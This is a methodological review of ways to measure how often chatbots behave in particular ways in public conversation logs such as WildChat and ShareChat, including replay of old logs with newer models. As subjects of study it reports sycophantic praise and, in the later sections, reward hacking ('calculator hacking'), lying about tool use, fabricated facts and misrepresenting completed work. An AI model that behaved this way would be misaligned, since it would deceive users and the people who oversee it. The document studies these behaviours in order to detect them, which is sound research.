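Comparing two AI systems is especially risky because a labeller may judge one more accurately than the other. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large marked biology answers from two other language models. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. Correcting both models' results with error rates measured on only one model's answers can be worse than making no correction,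 and in one case it gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Someone comparing flattery in GPT-4 and Vicuna would therefore need human-labelled replies from each.

### When a search finds nothing

A random sample with no cases still sets an upper limit on prevalence. If a behaviour occurs in a share $\theta$ of conversations, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent conversations is $(1 - \theta)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $\theta \approx 3/n$. So if people carefully read 300 random conversations and find no cases, they can be 95% confident that prevalence is below about 1%. With 3,000 conversations, the limit is about 0.1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 cases in a dataset of a million conversations.

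This assumes that the reader would recognise a case. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions, found that a model labeller caught only about a fifth of known kinds of defect and reported none in one set of conversations. The study argues that a count of zero cannot set an upper limit on the true rate without independent human labels, because the labeller might be unable to detect the defects. If human labels show that a labeller catches 20% of cases, the upper limit from 3,000 conversations rises from 0.1% to 0.5% (0.1% divided by 0.2).

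The conversations also have to be independent, and one user's usually aren't. Someone who shares every business plan with a chatbot may get flattered every time. Twenty of their conversations then say a lot about that person and little about anyone else. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with a number called the design effect, which for groups of equal size is:

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of conversations per user and $\rho$ measures how alike one user's conversations are, from 0 (no more alike than conversations from different users) to 1 (identical). With 1,000 conversations from 50 users and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the conversations hold about as much information as 95 from different people. If $\rho$ is 1, they hold only as much as 50. Repeated users also raise the upper limit when a search finds no cases. If 300 conversations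 come from 30 people and each person either always or never encounters the behaviour, the limit is about 10%, compared with about 1% if all 300 came from different people.

Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole users instead of single conversations when calculating a confidence interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used a similar method, repeatedly drawing 82 scientific papers at random, with replacement, and keeping all the comments on each paper together. In each round it also varied the sensitivity and specificity within their likely ranges, so the final interval covered uncertainty in both the sample and these two rates. Researchers using WildChat could remove automated traffic and then resample by hashed IP address. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* grouped its data by conversation, which helps with repeated exchanges within a conversation but not with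 repeated users.

### Combining human and model labels

A random human-labelled sample can give an unbiased prevalence estimate on its own. Model labels are worth adding if they make the estimate more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose taking the model's average over the whole dataset and subtracting the average error found in the human-labelled sample. A later version adds a weight, $\lambda$, for how much to rely on the model:

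$$\hat\theta = h + \lambda\,(P - s)$$

Here $h$ is the rate in the sample according to human labels, $s$ is the rate in the same sample according to the model's labels, and $P$ is the rate in the whole dataset according to the model's labels. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, while setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the model's labels.

Suppose the model flags 3.0% of 100,000 conversations. People label a random 1,000 of the 100,000 and find 12 cases. The model flags 31 of those 1,000, including 11 of the 12 cases.

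| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone, uncorrected | 3.0% | 2.9% to 3.1% |
| Human labels alone | 1.2% | 0.5% to 1.9% |
| Combined, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.1% | 0.2% to 2.0% |
| Combined, best $\lambda$ (about 0.35) | 1.2% | 0.6% to 1.7% |

The model alone gives by far the narrowest interval, but that interval is wrong. The original combined method does worse than the human labels alone because the model's many false alarms add noise. With the best weight, the model helps about as much as labelling another 460 conversations by hand. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed weight $\lambda$ keeps the estimate unbiased, however biased the model is, and that a well-chosen one makes the estimate at least as precise as human labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for calculating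 in advance how many human labels a study needs.

Lee and colleagues prefer the correction based on sensitivity and specificity because it works even when prevalence differs between the human-labelled sample and the dataset, provided the error rates are the same in both. Fiedler's results show that this condition can easily fail. A researcher who already has all of WildChat can draw the human-labelled sample at random from the conversations under study, so the weighted combination seems the safer choice.

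Many studies compare rates, for example to test whether flattery is more common when people describe personal distress. Labelling errors can create a difference that doesn't exist. If a model mislabels sympathy as flattery, it will produce more false positives in conversations about distress. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a study with labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals in its regression contained the true value only 40% of the time.

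Their solution, design-based supervised learning, replaces each model label with a corrected value:

$$\tilde{Y} = g + \frac{R}{\pi}\,(Y - g)$$

In this formula, $g$ is the predicted label, $Y$ is the human label, $\pi$ is the conversation's chance of selection for human labelling, and $R$ is 1 if a person labelled it and 0 otherwise. Most conversations keep their predicted label. If a person labels one conversation in 100 and finds a case where the prediction was 0, that conversation gets a value of 100, because it stands for about 100 conversations. Averages and regressions based on these values are correct in large samples, although the individual values look strange. The method requires researchers to know every conversation's chance of selection, and none can be zero. Egami and colleagues therefore rule out the common practice of checking only the conversations a search has flagged.

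### How the choice of model or prompt changes the conclusion

Two careful researchers could reach opposite conclusions by choosing different models or wording the same definition differently. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this might happen. The study used 18 models, with several prompts each, to produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks, such as identifying the ideology of a tweet, from 21 social-science datasets. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels.

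Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about half the time. These figures average the error rates for cases where the human labels showed a difference and cases where they showed none. GPT-4o found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed it in 32% of cases and got its direction wrong in another 4%.

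Someone who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference. Limiting the choice to the seven best models reduced this to 70%. Prompt style did little to predict which conclusions would be wrong, so researchers can't avoid the problem by choosing a detailed prompt. High agreement between human labellers didn't predict correct conclusions either.

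The study probably overstates the risk for someone using a current model, since GPT-4o and its contemporaries are now several generations old. It also counts any change in statistical significance as an error, even though results near the threshold change easily. But better labels do not eliminate the risk. On one task, labels that scored 0.93 out of 1 for accuracy still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

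Baumann and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the risk. Using 100 human labels and no model cut false discoveries to around 10%, compared with 30–38% for uncorrected model labels. Corrections such as Egami's also reduced false discoveries, but missed many more real differences. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall error rate was about 20%, lower than for any method that used a model. Model labels can still be useful for WildChat, where the behaviour may be so rare that 1,000 random conversations contain only a few cases. Given these error rates, though, researchers should choose the model and prompt before they see the result, then report the results from several reasonable alternatives.

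### Reading the cases that do not fit

After the count, the most useful conversations to read are those that contradict it or that labellers disagree about. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, reading the disagreements showed what the completion label was measuring, which a kappa or corrected prevalence could not have shown. At Pinterest, most false positives are borderline material, and the team uses them to make the labelling prompt more precise.

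A codebook should make it easy to find cases that its main categories don't cover. Potts and Sudhof included a "mystery failure" archetype for anything their other seven archetypes missed, and Opus used it for only ten of the 100,000 conversations. They take this as a sign that the other seven cover nearly everything. But they prompted Opus to use the category sparingly and to prefer another archetype if one fitted even partly, so the count would probably have been low even if the other seven fitted many conversations poorly. A better test would be to ask the labeller to rate how well the chosen archetype fits, then read the worst matches.

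A researcher checking Volpato and colleagues' finding that chatbots' language is uniformly positive would read the replies that open with a criticism. Most of these might be responses to users who had asked for bluntness or described dangerous plans. Either pattern would narrow the claim from chatbots in general to the conditions under which they flatter people, and the researcher could then check the narrower claim against the interviews. If this reading leads to a new definition, the researcher has to measure the labeller's errors again on fresh conversations, because the ones that prompted the change are no longer a fair test.

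## Comparing a behaviour across datasets, models and tasks

Even a careful count in one dataset can't show whether a behaviour is general to AI systems or specific to one website. Researchers can repeat the count in other settings, where the results may be consistent to different degrees. The weakest form of consistency is that the behaviour appears in every setting. A stronger form is that the same circumstances make it more likely in every setting. For example, assistants might praise people more when they describe a plan than when they ask for a fact. The strongest form is that the behaviour occurs at a similar rate in every setting.

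### What each strength requires

For presence, a few clear cases in each dataset are enough, even if the labeller misses most of the others.

To test whether a behaviour depends on the same condition in two datasets, researchers compare conversations with and without that condition within each dataset, using the same codes. This can work even if a dataset has an unusual mix of users, as long as it has enough conversations of both kinds. Researchers then test whether the effect differs between the datasets, since it can be statistically significant in only one of them merely because that dataset is larger.

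To claim that a behaviour occurs at similar rates across datasets, researchers need random samples, the same definition and unit of analysis, and a check of the labeller's errors in each dataset. They also need to decide in advance how close the rates must be to count as similar. If labellers find a behaviour in 5 of 100 conversations on one site and 8 of 100 on another, the difference isn't significant, but the second site's true rate could be anywhere from 4 points lower to 10 points higher than the first's. Researchers often report such a result as agreement, but it can't show that the rates are similar.

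Two assistants can show a behaviour at similar rates but under different conditions. For example, one might flatter 5% of its users because they are upset, and another might flatter 5% because they ask for feedback on essays.

### How the mix of tasks changes a rate

Imagine a behaviour that occurs in 10% of creative conversations and 2% of coding conversations on every site.

| Dataset | Creative | Coding | Overall rate of the behaviour |
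|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% of conversations | 20% | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4% |
| B | 20% of conversations | 80% | 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6% |

The behaviour looks more than twice as common in A, although the assistants in A and B behave identically. The solution is to give both datasets the same mix of tasks on paper, much as epidemiologists do when they compare death rates in populations of different ages:

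$$r_{\text{raw}} = \sum_k s_k\, r_k \qquad\qquad r_{\text{standardised}} = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the rate of the behaviour within task $k$, $s_k$ is that task's share of the dataset, and $w_k$ is a weight that is the same for every dataset. The weights add up to 1. If creative writing and coding each get a weight of 0.5, both datasets have a standardised rate of 6%.

Task mix can also hide a real difference. Suppose the rates are 5% for creative writing and 1% for coding in dataset A, and 10% and 2.75% in dataset B. Both datasets then have a raw rate of 4.2%. Weighting the two tasks equally gives standardised rates of 3.0% for A and 6.4% for B.

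The choice of weights matters most when one assistant has the higher rate in creative writing and the other in coding, because the weights then determine which has the higher overall rate. Publishing the rate for each task lets readers apply their own weights. Standardising also reduces precision when a dataset has few conversations of some kind. With 1,000 conversations in B, the raw rate of 3.6% has a 95% interval of about 2.4% to 4.8%, but the standardised rate of 6% has an interval of about 3.9% to 8.1%, because the 200 creative conversations now get half the weight. If B had no creative conversations, the standardised rate could not be calculated.

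Matching datasets by task also removes only the differences that the task labels capture. The label "creative" could cover a bedtime story on one site and explicit roleplay on another. Suh and Chang's classifier could still usually tell matched datasets apart.

*Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild* (Mysore, Das and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem in real data. It examines what people ask for after an assistant's first attempt at a text. Mysore, Das and colleagues started with WildChat-1M and 20.5 million Bing Copilot sessions from April to October 2024, kept English sessions with at least two user messages, and used automatic classifiers to find those about writing. This left 68,000 sessions from WildChat and, after random subsampling, 250,000 from Copilot. GPT-4o then labelled each user message as a new request or one of eleven kinds of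 follow-up.

The common follow-ups were similar in both. People revised their request, asked questions about the text, asked for more of it, or asked for changes to it. Explicit praise, complaints and courtesies each appeared in only 1–5% of sessions.

Mysore and colleagues also looked for follow-ups that tended to occur in the same session. On Copilot, questions formed a separate pattern, while in WildChat they occurred together with requests to change the style. Copilot users mostly wanted messages and professional documents, whereas WildChat users mostly wanted stories, scripts and fictional characters, and the researchers suspect that this explains the difference. Giving each kind of writing the same weight in both datasets would test this directly. If they are right, the patterns should become more alike.

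Revising the request accounts for 14.5% of the variance between sessions in one dataset and 14.6% in the other. The similarity doesn't mean that people revise requests at similar rates in both datasets, because these figures aren't the share of sessions in which people revise a request.

### The same condition in different datasets

The kind of writing also predicted what people did next in both datasets, even though the products and users were different. People who wanted something catchy, such as a product name or an email subject line, tended to ask for more options. People writing professional documents tended to ask about professional norms and add details that only they knew.

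Revising the request was the leading pattern in both datasets, but none of the kinds of writing the researchers examined made it significantly more likely in both. They suggest that it may depend on how satisfied people are with a particular system.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied how people and assistants establish that they understand each other, and found different rates but a shared condition. It used 55,344 conversations from WildChat, 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat and 490 from MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled each message, and one group of labels covered signs of trouble, such as the user correcting a misunderstanding or rephrasing a request.

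| | WildChat | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble in the first turn | 12% | 8% |
| Trouble in the next turn, if the first had trouble | 30% | 32% |

Trouble was more common at the start in WildChat than in Bing Chat, and the samples are too large for chance to explain the difference. In both datasets, trouble was much more likely after earlier trouble. Its probability rose by a factor of 2.5 in WildChat and 4 in Bing Chat, or by 18 and 24 percentage points. Two effects can look similar as ratios but different in percentage points, or the reverse, so researchers should choose the scale before seeing the data.

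Shaikh and colleagues conclude that early failures compound, but some conversations may instead be difficult throughout, perhaps because the user never explains what they want. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* separates these explanations for a related behaviour, users questioning a chatbot's answers. Across ShareChat and WildChat together, users who had questioned the previous answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one. When the study compared turns within the same conversation, the difference shrank to between −2.9 and +7.6 points, depending on the method and the length of the conversations. Most of the original gap therefore came from differences between conversations. The pattern in Bing Chat and WildChat could have the same explanation, so finding it in both datasets is stronger evidence that the pattern is regular than that early failures cause later ones.

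### Comparing the two speakers instead of the two datasets

When datasets differ too much to compare rates directly, researchers can compare users with assistants within each dataset. Shaikh and colleagues found that users in WildChat and Bing Chat asked follow-up questions 15.6 times as often as the assistants did. In MultiWOZ, where people played both parts, the ratio was 1.7.

Ratios like these don't show which speaker's behaviour changed. The study's statement that language models clarify three times less often than humans comes from AI assistants asking for clarification in 2% of their turns and their users in 6%. But the people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns, and their users in 3%. The gap is therefore larger with AI mainly because users had more to clarify. This is uncertain, because the tasks differ and the human-labelled test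 set contained only seven requests for clarification.

In *Talking Past the Machine*, Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026) analysed 15,881 long WildChat conversations and 10,784 conversations between pairs of people from the Topical-Chat dataset. As a rule, they compared speakers within each dataset and avoided comparing absolute levels between the two. ChatGPT used more moral language than the user on all five values they measured, with the largest gaps for loyalty and authority. The differences between two people were small.

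This design removes differences that affect both speakers equally, such as how often moral topics come up in a dataset, but not differences between the speakers' roles. Topical-Chat pairs two equals, while WildChat pairs someone asking for help with a system providing it, and a human adviser might also moralise more than a client. MultiWOZ's human assistants would be closer in role to the system in WildChat.

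### When datasets disagree

The most detailed comparison of ShareChat and WildChat is *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, which pairs each assistant reply with the user's next message. It uses 311,591 pairs from ShareChat (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity) and 177,692 from US English conversations in WildChat-4.8M. An open language model, Qwen3-30B, labelled each user message as accepting the reply, checking it (for example by asking for a source), challenging it, or not engaging with a checkable claim. The study calls checking and challenging "scrutiny".

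Among messages that engaged with a checkable claim, 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat showed scrutiny. As a share of all pairs, the figures are about 24.4% and 16.8%. This gap is wider because a smaller share of WildChat messages engaged with a claim.

The raw rates also depend on what people were doing. The study identified the tenth of longer conversations with the most scrutiny. These made up 14.0% of conversations about technical help but 5.2% of those about writing. A dataset with more writing would therefore show less scrutiny even if its users were equally sceptical, so standardising by topic would be a sensible next step.

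The study then examined which features of a reply were associated with scrutiny. The result for refusals was fairly consistent, with users in both datasets more likely to check or challenge a reply that contained one. The results for reasoning traces, which are pieces of a model's displayed thinking, differed between the datasets. In ShareChat, users checked and challenged replies with traces more often than other replies, and the ratio of checks to challenges was 12% lower. In WildChat, they challenged replies with traces less often and checked them about as often, and the ratio was 16% higher.

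The study tested these effects within each dataset but not the difference between datasets. A rough calculation from its confidence intervals puts WildChat's ratio at about 1.32 times ShareChat's (95% interval 1.17 to 1.49), so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

The cause of the reversal is much less clear. According to the paper, the two collections differ in export formats, users and models. The sample also limits WildChat, but not ShareChat, to the United States. The reasoning traces may not be comparable either, because ShareChat preserves some of Grok's displayed reasoning while WildChat contains only OpenAI models, so "reasoning trace" could mean different text in each. A narrower comparison would use only ChatGPT conversations from ShareChat and match them with WildChat by month, country and topic. If the reversal disappeared, differences in products or users would be the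 likely explanation.

Labelling errors could also differ between datasets, but the human check of the positive labels found no significant difference in accuracy.

An older conflict concerns what people use chatbots for. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* extracted 507,714 ChatGPT interactions from screenshots people had posted on Twitter by May 2023. Annotators sorted 6,553 of them, about 500 from each of 14 languages.

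| Use | Share of labelled screenshots |
|---|---|
| Searching for information | 35.6% |
| Asking for the chatbot's preferences or a personal answer | 26.4% |
| Help with business or creative tasks | 22.0% |
| Conversation | 6.3% |
| Humour and riddles | 4.9% |
| Other | 4.9% |

Writing seems more common in WildChat than in the Twitter screenshots. Mysore and colleagues classified 42% of WildChat's English sessions as writing, counting only sessions with at least two user messages. Business and creative tasks, a broader category than writing, make up only 22% of the Twitter screenshots, or 27% with humour added. The categories and languages don't match exactly, but differences in definition seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

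The most likely explanation is selection, because people would sooner tweet a chatbot's opinion of a president than a competent cover letter. The screenshots also come from ChatGPT's first months, when people were still finding out what it would say, whereas WildChat began in April 2023. According to the study, posted interactions may represent only a fraction of actual use. WildChat's users are unusual too, so neither dataset can be used to correct the other's rates. The screenshots are still good evidence of which replies people found worth sharing, and interviewees recruited through social media will probably mention the same ones.

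### A proposed test for opening praise and closing offers

The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented unless they come from a named study. It starts with *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), which collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments written between July and December 2025 in a Reddit community about ChatGPT. Users complained that ChatGPT's replies open with praise for the question and close with an offer such as "Would you like me to...". Some thought the offers were meant to keep them talking.

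Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for 73 terms related to flattery and agreement, so the collection cannot show how common either habit is. People who got an ordinary first sentence had no reason to post about it. The study also paraphrases its quotations to protect users, so a labeller should work from definitions rather than search a conversation dataset for the quoted wording.

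| Code | Count it when | Do not count it when |
|---|---|---|
| Opening praise | The first sentence praises the user, the question or the idea | The reply only agrees to help, gives thanks or expresses sympathy |
| Closing offer | The last sentence offers a specific piece of further work | The assistant needs the answer to finish the current task |
| General invitation | The last sentence invites more questions without naming any work | It offers something specific |

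The third code separates the older "let me know if you need anything else" from the behaviour in the newer complaint. Shaikh and colleagues found that assistants rarely asked follow-up questions, but this may not mean that closing offers were once rare. Their label covers questions that seek additional information, and an offer to turn an answer into a table may not count as one.

After cleaning WildChat-4.8M, researchers could draw random replies for each combination of model version, half-year and task, with no more than one conversation per hashed IP address. Labellers should not see the model or the date. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15% in the share of replies that open with praise, they would need about 140 independent replies from each of two versions. For a rise from 5% to 7%, they would need about 2,200 from each.

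The older models should have enough data, but the newest may not. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini account for 34.6% and 8.5% of Mitiaeva and Xiao's sample, or roughly 5,500 and 1,350 conversations if these are shares of conversations. (They name WildChat's first release as their source, though it ended before either model came out.)

The next step is to standardise each rate by task and arrange the results by version and date. The table shows an invented result for opening praise.

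| | Early 2024 | Late 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 3% | 3% | No longer available |
| Version B | Not yet released | 9% | 10% |
| Version C | Not yet released | Not yet released | 18% |

The behaviour stays almost constant over time within each version but differs between versions available in the same period, so the rise comes from newer models replacing older ones. If it had risen in versions A and B together, a change in the users or their requests would be a better explanation. Real data will be harder to interpret, because even people who used WildChat's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chatbots in the same month may have chosen them for different reasons. Rerunning the old prompts on newer models would hold the requests constant.

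The complaint also suggests that opening with praise and closing with an offer go together. If 20% of replies open with praise and 30% close with an offer, 6% would do both by chance. A much higher figure would point to a common style. Users also say the praise comes regardless of what they wrote. Similar rates of praise in replies to people who present an idea and people who ask for a fact would support that claim.

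Finding neither habit in chats from 2023 would not refute the Reddit users, who were describing ChatGPT in late 2025. Some of them named GPT-5, which is newer than any model in WildChat. WildChat also lacks ChatGPT's system prompt, which could include an instruction to end with an offer. If the habits were absent in 2023 and became more frequent later, that would support the users who said the tone had changed between versions. Frequent praise in 2023 would be evidence that the habit is not new, but not that the users were wrong about it existing.

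A fairer test of the complaint would use ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations from July to October 2025, which come from the same product and overlap with the Reddit posts by four months. ShareChat may overrepresent flattering replies, so a low rate of opening praise would be fairly strong evidence against the user's claim that replies "always" start with praise, while a high rate would be harder to interpret.

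The dates in ShareChat could also help examine a disagreement among the Reddit users. One said that the April release of GPT-4o was objective but that versions after May were too agreeable. Another blamed GPT-4o for convincing people that they were geniuses. Comparing ShareChat's ChatGPT replies from the weeks before and after each change would test the first account more directly than comparing WildChat replies, because the versions of GPT-4o in OpenAI's API may not have changed when ChatGPT did.

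## Replaying logged conversations with newer models

Replay means giving a recorded conversation to another model and studying the new reply. For example, WildChat contains no replies from GPT-5.4, so researchers cannot search it to find out whether GPT-5.4 praises people's plans. But they can send GPT-5.4 the requests in WildChat and read its replies.

Replay also makes models easier to compare, because they all answer the same messages from the same users.

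It is less obvious that requests from 2023 can show how a model treats people in 2026. Checking this requires the new model's real conversations, which usually only its developer has. Researchers at OpenAI have checked it for some of the company's models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and test it mainly on recent ChatGPT conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) focus on WildChat in a companion blog post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*

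### The steps

OpenAI uses replay to forecast how often a model will misbehave before releasing it. With a public dataset, the procedure is:

1. Draw a random sample of conversations.
2. Choose a user message in each one. Keep everything up to the end of that message, which Williams and colleagues call the prefix, and delete the rest.
3. Give each prefix to the new model and have it write the next reply.
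4. Apply the codebook to the new reply, using the earlier messages only as context.
5. Divide the number of replies that have a label by the total number of replies.

Before counting, Williams and colleagues also automatically search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on their list. They then finalise the grading instructions. After the model's release, they apply the same instructions to its real conversations and compare the two rates.

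The choice of message in step 2 affects the result. The WildChat test replaced the last reply in each conversation, so every conversation counted once. Drawing from all user messages would give long conversations more weight, which would change the measured rate if the behaviour depends on conversation length.

The logged reply is a poor baseline for the newer model's reply, because the two come from different set-ups as well as different models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) instead compares two replays of conversations from GPT-5.5's users, one with GPT-5.5 and one with the new GPT-5.6 Sol, so that any quirk of the replay software would affect both. OpenAI forecast about 40% more disallowed sexual content from the new model (0.07% of replies instead of 0.05%) and about the same amount of disallowed content overall.

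### Why the conversation has to stop there

Suppose a WildChat user writes that they are leaving their job to avoid a colleague. The old model calls this a brave decision, and the user answers, "Thanks, I'll tell my boss tomorrow." In the replay, the new model asks how long the user's savings would last. The recorded thanks were a reply to the old model, and anyone who read them as a reply to the new one would wrongly conclude that it had encouraged the user to resign.

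Deleting the later messages loses useful evidence. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), language models searched ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. Conversations with such signs were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete some data, and the assistant's code deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and complained. If a new model wrote the same macro in a replay, a labeller would have to spot the problem from the ambiguous request and the code alone.

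ChatGPT ended nearly every message to another user with the same offer of further help, over eight turns, until the user asked it to stop. A large sample of replayed replies can show how common such offers are, but not whether one assistant would keep repeating them until the user objected.

With a long prefix, the new model may also pick up the tone of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which wrote the assistant's earlier messages. Replaying only the user's first message avoids this, but then the results apply only to the openings of conversations.

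A second language model can play the user and continue the conversation by responding to whatever the tested model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports tests of this kind for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the results do not estimate what happens in ordinary use. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. But their graders judge one reply at a time, so this is weak evidence about behaviour that builds up gradually.

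### How far off a prediction is

Williams and colleagues measure error as a ratio. If $r_1$ is the rate in the replay and $r_2$ is the rate in production, the error is:

$$\max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2},\ \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)$$

A perfect prediction has an error of 1. Predicting twice the real rate and predicting half of it both give an error of 2. The ratio would be infinite if one side had no cases, so they first smooth each rate. For $K$ cases among $N$ replies, the smoothed rate is:

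$$\frac{K + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N + 1}$$

Suppose a replay finds 3 cases in 100,000 replies and production has 10 in 200,000. The smoothed rates are 3.5/100,001 and 10.5/200,001, or about 3.5 and 5.25 per 100,000. Dividing the larger by the smaller gives an error of 1.5, compared with 1.67 without smoothing. If the replay had found no cases, its smoothed rate would be about 0.5 per 100,000 and the error would be about 10.5.

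With counts this small, chance alone can produce such an error. Three cases in 100,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6 to 8.8 per 100,000, which easily includes the production rate. A replay with no cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per 100,000.

### Testing WildChat against real ChatGPT use

Sheahan and Carroll drew roughly 100,000 random conversations from the first WildChat release. They generated new final replies with OpenAI o3 and the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 Thinking then graded every reply for 19 categories of bad behaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, and eight were kinds of misalignment, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The production rates for these behaviours came from at least about 200,000 real conversations per model.

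The predictions were informative but imprecise. Their correlation with production rates was 0.65, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate. If the replay predicts 10 cases per 100,000, the real rate could plausibly be anything from about 1 to 110.

That correlation is limited evidence about differences between individual models. The rates span four orders of magnitude, so a method that only separated common categories from rare ones would also produce a positive correlation. Sheahan and Carroll therefore ranked the five models within each category, once by their WildChat rate and once by their production rate. The mean rank correlation across 18 categories was 0.57, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. A permutation test put the probability of shuffled data agreeing this well at about 1 in 50,000. WildChat can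 therefore reveal some real differences between models, though the two rankings often differ within a given category.

Williams and colleagues report a similar result for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The WildChat replay correctly identified which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance.

The two publications give different average errors because they cover different models, and some of the averages cover only the misalignment categories.

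| Source | Models | Conversations replayed | Categories | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 | Recent ChatGPT conversations | All | 1.75 |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 | WildChat | All | 2.44 |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 | WildChat | Misalignment, grader sees the model's reasoning | 2.5 |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 | WildChat | Misalignment, grader does not see it | 3.1 |
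| Sheahan and Carroll | The same three, o3 and GPT-5 | WildChat | Misalignment, grader sees the model's reasoning | 3.6 |
| Sheahan and Carroll | The same three, o3 and GPT-5 | WildChat | Misalignment, grader does not see it | 4.0 |

The rows without reasoning matter most to outsiders, who cannot normally see the full reasoning a model writes before its reply. The average gets only slightly worse without it, and the difference was not statistically significant in the three-model comparison. Some categories get much worse, such as concealed uncertainty, where the model presents a guess as a fact and the error roughly tripled. A confident sentence looks the same whether or not the model's reasoning contained doubts. O'Brien and colleagues had the same difficulty with users' beliefs.

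### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search, which was new to OpenAI's researchers. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking and describe it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to do something that scores well in training without doing what its makers wanted.

None of the original WildChat replies could contain calculator hacking, because the chatbot had no browser. Yet when Sheahan and Carroll replayed WildChat with GPT-5.1, the behaviour appeared at a similar rate to the one in real use. This is the strongest argument for using replay to check interview findings about current products, because ordinary requests from an old log can elicit behaviour from a new model that appears nowhere in the log.

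The WildChat result shows that replay can reproduce a behaviour that researchers already know how to grade, but discovering a new one is harder. Williams and colleagues tested whether replay could help with discovery by running their automated search on replayed ChatGPT conversations, and found that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. They tested this retrospectively on one fairly common behaviour, so the result is only limited evidence that the search would catch others.

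Calculator hacking was also the biggest failure in the forecasts for GPT-5.4. The table below shows rates per 100,000 replies for selected categories. The forecasts come from replaying ChatGPT conversations that people had with GPT-5.2.

| Category | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 | Error | Error if one assumes GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
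| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

Replay greatly underestimated calculator hacking, and assuming that the rate had not changed since GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate. Replay was more accurate than that assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories in this test, and its average score was no better. However, it was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where a forecast is most useful.

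The largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay software and ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues showed this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the requests were the same as in production, so any large gap had to come from the set-up. They estimate that with a perfect set-up, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The same problem affects anyone replaying WildChat through an API. If GPT-5.1 had no browser in the replay, calculator hacking would never appear, and its absence would not be evidence about ChatGPT.

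### Where models use tools

Predictions from WildChat are least accurate for agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Sheahan and Carroll consider six of their eight misalignment categories most relevant to such work: calculator hacking, lying about tools, fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, misrepresenting completed work and promising work in the background. They report that errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the other categories.

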